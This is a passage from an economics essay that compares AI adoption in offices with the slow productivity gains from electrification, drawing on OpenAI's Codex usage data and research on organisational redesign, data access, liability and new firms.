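Factory owners had to move heavy machines and sometimes put up new buildings, whereas an insurer has to change its software, permissions, job descriptions and rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, argue that this difference could make the transition faster. They accept David's account of the factories, including the high cost of redesigning a plant, but think that workers and firms can try out new ways of working with AI agents at relatively low cost. For example, an insurer could run last week's claims through a different sequence of steps on a copy of its records and drop the idea if it failed. A mill owner could not easily rearrange the looms for a week-long trial.

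Johnston and colleagues all worked for OpenAI, as employees or paid contractors, and they studied its agent Codex, which writes software and does other office work. Their own usage data for June 2026 provide a test of the argument:

| | Organisations outside OpenAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users who used Codex in the previous four weeks | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex users who ran more than one agent at a time | 32.6% | 89.3% |
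| Codex users who used "skills", or saved instructions for repeated work | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Only about one in twenty AI users at outside organisations appear to have used saved instructions for an agent (17.3 percent multiplied by 30.4 percent). Those organisations had access to the same product as OpenAI's staff, so the AI's abilities can't explain the gap. Johnston and colleagues attribute it to differences in access to files, management expectations, staff skills and arrangements for reviewing work. OpenAI's staff also know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits.

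OpenAI changed its habits quickly. In January, Codex produced almost none of the AI output in departments such as legal and recruiting. By early April its share was about 20 percent, and within another month it was about 75 percent, helped by a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Outside organisations in June 2026 looked much like OpenAI in the second half of 2025. If they follow the same path, they are less than a year behind, but they may not.

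These figures also measure activity rather than results. The typical legal employee at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely did not complete 13 times as much legal work. The evidence therefore supports the claim that experiments are cheap, but does little to show whether they lead to a better process.

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, made the case for reorganisation in a February 2026 essay, *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs*. The essay draws on her research on firms' use of AI and on the parallel with electrification, according to Orange Pill Wiki's *AI Organizational Transformation*. Using British data, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues found in *More than Just Plug & Play* (2026) that AI adoption is more strongly linked to organisational capital, which includes good management practices, than the adoption of other technologies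 is. Firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI. These are correlations with adoption, not with gains from using AI. Still, if AI depends on management more than earlier technologies did, not needing new buildings may not help a badly run firm much.

Some reorganisation needs neither new buildings nor new software. Rinehart (2026), in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, describes a simulation based on a study of staff at Slovakia's central bank, in which moving people to the tasks where AI helped them most raised total output by more than 7 percent. The bank would still have to persuade people to change jobs, which the simulation leaves out.

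### Access to power and access to AI

Many factories had to wait for a power line, and those near cheap hydroelectric power benefited within a decade or two. Offices can get AI over networks they already have, and an insurer can subscribe in an afternoon. This easier access is the best reason to expect a shorter delay than the four decades usually quoted for electricity, because much of that time passed before owners could buy cheap power. The simulation of milling also supports this expectation, since technologies with low fixed costs spread much faster in it.

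But a subscription to an AI service doesn't give the AI access to an insurer's policy records. In the business surveys that Rinehart collected, managers blamed slow adoption on fragmented, low-quality data and on computer systems that don't connect with one another. A utility could supply a hundred factories from one line, but each insurer has to clean up its own records. Software suppliers can reduce the work by building one connection for everyone who uses the same package, but not for a claims system that an insurer's own staff wrote in the 1980s.

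Cost seems to explain the pace of adoption less well for AI than it did for electricity. Coyle and colleagues point out that the cost of AI is falling rapidly, yet some firms adopt it much faster than others.

### Models that change within months

An electric motor bought in 1920 could run for decades. That gave the owner time to recover the cost of rearranging a factory around it, but also a reason to keep the arrangement after a better one came along. A firm that rents an AI model has no such machine to scrap. If the insurer has already rebuilt its claims process, a better model may improve the process without another rebuild.

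Rapid improvement can also be a reason to wait. Suppose the insurer could rebuild the process now for $3 million and save $1 million a year, and that better models halve the cost of rebuilding every year. Waiting a year loses $1 million in savings but cuts the cost by $1.5 million, so the insurer should wait. After that, waiting another year would cut the cost by only $0.75 million, so it should start. In this example, fast progress justifies a delay of one year, much shorter than the wait for unit drive.

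Managers can't know the rate of progress in advance, though. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, recalls that betting markets expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in 2035. A mathematician working with an AI model proved it a few weeks after that forecast. A firm that plans a three-year redesign around what AI can do today will probably include some steps that later models make unnecessary, such as a check for errors they no longer make.

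Personal computers are a more recent cautionary example than electric motors. In the early 1980s many offices bought dedicated word processors for contracts, forms and other repetitive documents. Personal computers soon replaced them because they were more flexible and could run new software. According to David and Wright, the new machines improved the look of documents but did very little to change how groups worked together. Many ended up imitating the simple terminals that staff had used to reach the mainframe. Firms began with the uses that were easiest to organise. David concluded that the general-purpose personal computer had delayed the reorganisation that would have raised productivity more directly.

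General chatbots might do the same. They are easy to give to employees, they improve the wording of emails and reports, and companies have adopted them far more readily than tools built for a single process.

### Can AI agents do the redesign?

An AI agent can do part of the work of reorganising an office, whereas an electric motor couldn't design a new factory layout. The agent can read old programs, convert records and write the software that connects two systems. These tasks make up much of the "co-invention" that Bresnahan and Greenstein thought had slowed down banks and insurers in the 1990s.

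How much time this saves depends on how much of the project is technical work. Suppose that rebuilding a claims process takes 10,000 hours, with 6,000 spent on code and records and 4,000 on deciding who may approve what, training staff and trying the process on real customers. If agents cut the technical work by 90 percent, the project still takes 4,600 hours. Savings on that scale would roughly halve a ten-year transition, but shortening it to a few months would require the other 4,000 hours to shrink too.

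Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will shrink as quickly. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with an easily checked answer and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Converting policy records is easy to check because someone can compare the new records with the old, but it is harder to check a decision about how an insurer should treat a grieving customer with an incomplete form. The rejected papers are only indirect evidence about office redesign, though, and the result may not hold for long because models are improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

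Another problem is that AI agents have to work with one another and with people. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, argue that the economy will change when AI agents can coordinate well enough, and that tests of a single system don't measure this. Mollick thinks that AI is still a "single-player" technology, and that a company with 10,000 AI users therefore has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. If they are right, a model that scores higher on tests may do little for the insurer until it can also coordinate intake, fraud checks and payment.

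The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at every kind of task, doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". On that view, better agents would shift the human work of running an office rather than end it. The online retailer's contested-payments agent shows that AI can take over a series of steps, but people had chosen those steps.

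### Law, liability and sign-offs

Some steps in an office exist because a law or a regulator requires them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that where safety matters, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. In a later essay, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery but a clinical trial still takes years. They go on to ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster.

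Even if the law requires a supervisor's signature, AI could still save most of the labour. In the opening example, the supervisor's approval takes 20 of the 150 minutes of work on a claim, so the insurer would save 87 percent of the labour if AI did everything else. But a supervisor who is personally liable for mistakes may insist on repeating the 60 minutes of checks before signing, which would reduce the saving to 47 percent. The saving therefore depends largely on whether the law lets the supervisor rely on the AI's checks.

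Firms also impose many sign-offs on themselves. Neely (2026), who advises companies, writes in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that some approval chains have good reasons behind them and others are "simply habit wearing a compliance badge". He admits that a firm in a hurry can remove a control and later wish it had kept it. DeMent (2026), in a consultant's opinion article, *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, argues that many companies appoint someone to look after a whole process, such as everything from a customer's order to the payment, but don't give them authority over the parts that sales, supply and finance decide. Each department can then meet its targets while the customer waits. Both writers sell advice, and neither gives good evidence of how common these problems are, though the problems are familiar.

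Earlier technologies also faced legal obstacles, such as town-by-town regulation of utilities and doubts about records on magnetic tape. These obstacles were eventually overcome, but that history doesn't help to predict when the legal obstacles to AI will be.

### Old firms or new ones

A law that requires a signature applies equally to new and established insurers. But the other obstacles mainly affect established firms, which suggests that new firms built around AI should pull ahead, as new mills did with steam.

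OpenAI is the closest example of such a firm with detailed usage data, and its staff do work differently. In one week in June 2026, 28.6 percent of its Codex users had at least five agents running at once. These people spend part of their day assigning work to agents and reviewing it. But OpenAI sells the tool and employs many of the world's experts on it, and the usage data don't show whether it produces more per employee than a conventional software company. Its experience is weak evidence about a new insurer that hires ordinary claims handlers.

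The startups that studied how others had reorganised also did better, but nobody has yet shown that firms like these are taking large numbers of customers from established insurers or banks. A new insurer needs a licence, capital to pay claims, and customers who trust it, and AI doesn't make any of these much easier to get.

Large firms are adopting AI faster than small ones. In Coyle and colleagues' British data, 44.4 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it by 2025, compared with 24.3 percent of firms with fewer than ten. The researchers worry that this will widen the productivity gap between large and small firms. But adopting AI is only a first step, and older American factories had worse results after adopting it than younger ones did.

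Executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively tell Mollick that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and now finish projects that used to occupy dozens of people for months. These teams work across legal, marketing, engineering and sales, and cause bitter internal fights. The accounts are anecdotal and the multiples are probably exaggerated. If they are even partly true, some established firms already contain the equivalent of a new entrant. The firm might spread the team's methods, or the team might leave and start a competitor.

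An investor could also buy an established insurer or accounting firm and rebuild it. The buyer would get the customers, the licence and the records, and would have less loyalty to the old departments. It would still have to pay to convert the old systems, so buying a firm reduces internal politics more than switching barriers. This approach is most profitable where the old firm struggles because nobody has the authority to change the process.

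Customers may gain more than any of these firms if competition forces them to pass on their savings. Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that a transformative technology becomes cheap and then shrinks as a share of the economy. Paying for an hour of good reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second in the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British output. She expects growth to depend on unsolved human problems, and value to shift towards relationships and trust.

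### One success, chosen in hindsight

Even if AI matched electricity on all these points, the comparison would suffer from selection bias. Economists compare AI with electricity because electricity eventually raised productivity. Technologies that never did so get little attention, so the well-known examples of delayed gains are all cases where the gains arrived.

Suppose an economist gives AI an even chance of eventually producing a productivity surge. Suppose also that 8 in 10 technologies that produce a surge have weak productivity figures at first, as do all technologies that never produce one. Weak figures for AI should then lower the estimate from 50 to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). Electricity's slow start is a reason not to lower it much further, but it can't be a reason to raise it.

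Comparing AI with steam as well as electricity helps a little. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, according to an article published by the IMF (2025). This was partly because the industries using steam were at first too small to affect the whole economy, however well they reorganised.

Tractors may have been delayed for another reason, the limits of the early machines. They spread through America's Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took two more decades to reach the Corn Belt. Rinehart compares AI with the first stage of tractor adoption and concludes that firms must be ready to reorganise. But the research he cites, by Daniel Gross, fits the other explanation at least as well. Early tractors suited only narrow uses, and tractors spread widely once manufacturers offered more versatile models such as the Farmall. If AI is like the tractor,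 better AI models could end much of the delay without firms having to change much.

Critics of David's original comparison argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common. Triplett, for example, thought that the timing of unit drive offered no guide to computers because their prices were falling much faster than electricity's had. David replied with figures from the period when electricity was spreading. After allowing for inflation, the price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade, and by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. By one estimate, the price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993.

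This reply is only partly convincing. David himself matched the computer years with 1892 to 1903, when electricity was getting cheaper much more slowly. His other figures look closer. The share of factory power from secondary motors grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. But the computer data stopped in 1992, and David extrapolated the last five years.

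His better argument was that the pace depends on how hard it is to change everything connected with the technology, such as buildings, jobs and routines, and not just on prices. The same argument would apply to today's claim that AI is simply faster than electricity was. It is reasonable, and it fits the gap between OpenAI and its customers. But it also means that almost no evidence about the technology itself could count against the comparison, so the comparison has to be judged by its forecasts.

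David concluded that new technical and organisational developments were likely to bring a sustained surge in total factor productivity over the following decades. American productivity grew quickly for a few years around 2000, but growth slowed after 2004.
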